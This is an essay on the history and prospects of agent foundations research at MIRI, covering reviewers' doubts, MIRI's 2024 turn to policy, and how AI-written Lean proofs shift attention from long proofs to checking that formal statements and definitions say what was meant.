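In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers. One expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it helps, and doubted that problems in the foundations of logic were relevant to them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and gave other reasons for using it:

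- Logic is the main tool mathematicians have for expressing claims like "this program outputs 7".
- Any general AI will have to manage uncertainty about things it lacks the time to deduce. Probabilities for logical sentences are the simplest formal setting in which to study this.
- Diagonalization does not affect only systems based on logic. If a heuristic approximates an ideal method that fails, the heuristic will probably fail too.

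The first two are good reasons to learn how to write claims about programs as sentences of arithmetic. The third is less convincing as a defense of work on the Löbian obstacle, because an approximation can avoid a problem that the exact version cannot, as with the self-trust of logical inductors. Soares agreed with a reviewer that well-founded probabilistic reasoning would probably not face similar problems with self-reference.

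Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, set out broader doubts in 2017 about what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This included logical uncertainty, decision theory and reasoning about smarter successors. Dewey put the chance that a mature version of this work would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 percent if there were little other alignment research, and at about 10 percent given the other research that was likely. There were three main reasons:

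- Dewey knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict or fix problems in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the obvious candidates.
- Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, including those Dewey considered thoughtful about the risks.
- Training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of looked more promising.

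Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better precedent for useful theory. Soares did not expect anyone to prove an AI system literally safe, but worried that choices which seem minor early in a design can be very hard to undo. One example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security flaws.

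Dewey thought the work was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. Later developments support this doubt, since today's leading systems are trained neural networks. The alternative, having humans approve of a system's reasoning, has also turned out to be difficult. Humans must be able to see the reasoning, and Levine notes that new models can increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down.

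Even at 10 percent, Dewey was keen to fund at least some of the work, because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it. Similarly, a small chance of success may be worth pursuing for a newcomer who is unusually well suited to the work, if few others are trying.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Its agent foundations team left that summer. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet secured funding.

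MIRI's stated reason is about how much time is left, and it applies to most technical alignment work. It is not evidence against any particular theorem, or that researchers need less logic. But the change matters to someone planning a career, because the organization that had supported much of this research no longer had a team for it.

### What AI provers change

AI systems can now write very long formal proofs, as they did for the Lean library on programs with limited proof search. Because Lean checks every proof, Duclaux and colleagues call a proof's origin "irrelevant to its validity". But Lean only checks that the proof proves the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant.

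Suppose an AI system produces a checked proof of a theorem labeled "PA proves its own consistency". If the file defines "proof" in Rosser's modified sense, the theorem is correct and compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, although the label seems to contradict it if PA is consistent. Only a reader who checks the definition and knows that the choice of provability predicate matters will see why.

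A subtler example comes from the Lean library. One word in each theorem about a match shows whether the outcome holds for every search limit k or only for sufficiently large k. DupocBot defects against CupodBot at every k, but cooperates with itself only when k is large enough. Someone who overlooked that word might expect two copies of DupocBot with a small search limit to cooperate.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems misstate theorems when translating them into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that Lean accepted as well-formed for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two AI judges considered only 57.7 percent faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to real errors, such as a missing hypothesis or a changed conclusion.

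Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 well-formed translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only four. So a person who can check translations may soon add little when the material is textbook mathematics.

Other projects have built the check into their procedures. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system that counts a faithful statement with no proof as progress, but withdraws a proved statement that misrepresents the textbook. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), a registry of Lean proofs called Palomar adds an AI review of whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one, with a warning in its policy that this is not expert review. In the library Tau Ceti, definitions formalized by AI systems start out as untrusted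 and gain trust as they survive hostile review and support later results.

Thirty-two mathematicians who met in October 2026 wanted people to keep a central role. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that subject experts guide how formal libraries are built and maintained.

Research on agents depends on such experts more than textbook mathematics does, because part of the work in agent foundations is deciding what "trust" or "exploit" should mean, while the meaning of a textbook's theorems is already settled.

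AI models may share even this part of the work with people. One night in July 2026, an AI model wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine. Another model then checked whether the problems were open, clear and plausibly relevant to safety, and those that passed became the starting point of Levine's public collection.

For now, it makes sense to spend less time on long technical proofs and more on statements and definitions. A newcomer can probably skip the dozen-page proof of D3, since AI agents have already handled a harder version that tracks proof length. The short proof of Löb's theorem is still worth working through by hand, because a reader who knows why D1 applies only to theorems will notice if a formal version states (□φ → φ) → φ instead of □(□φ → φ) → □φ.
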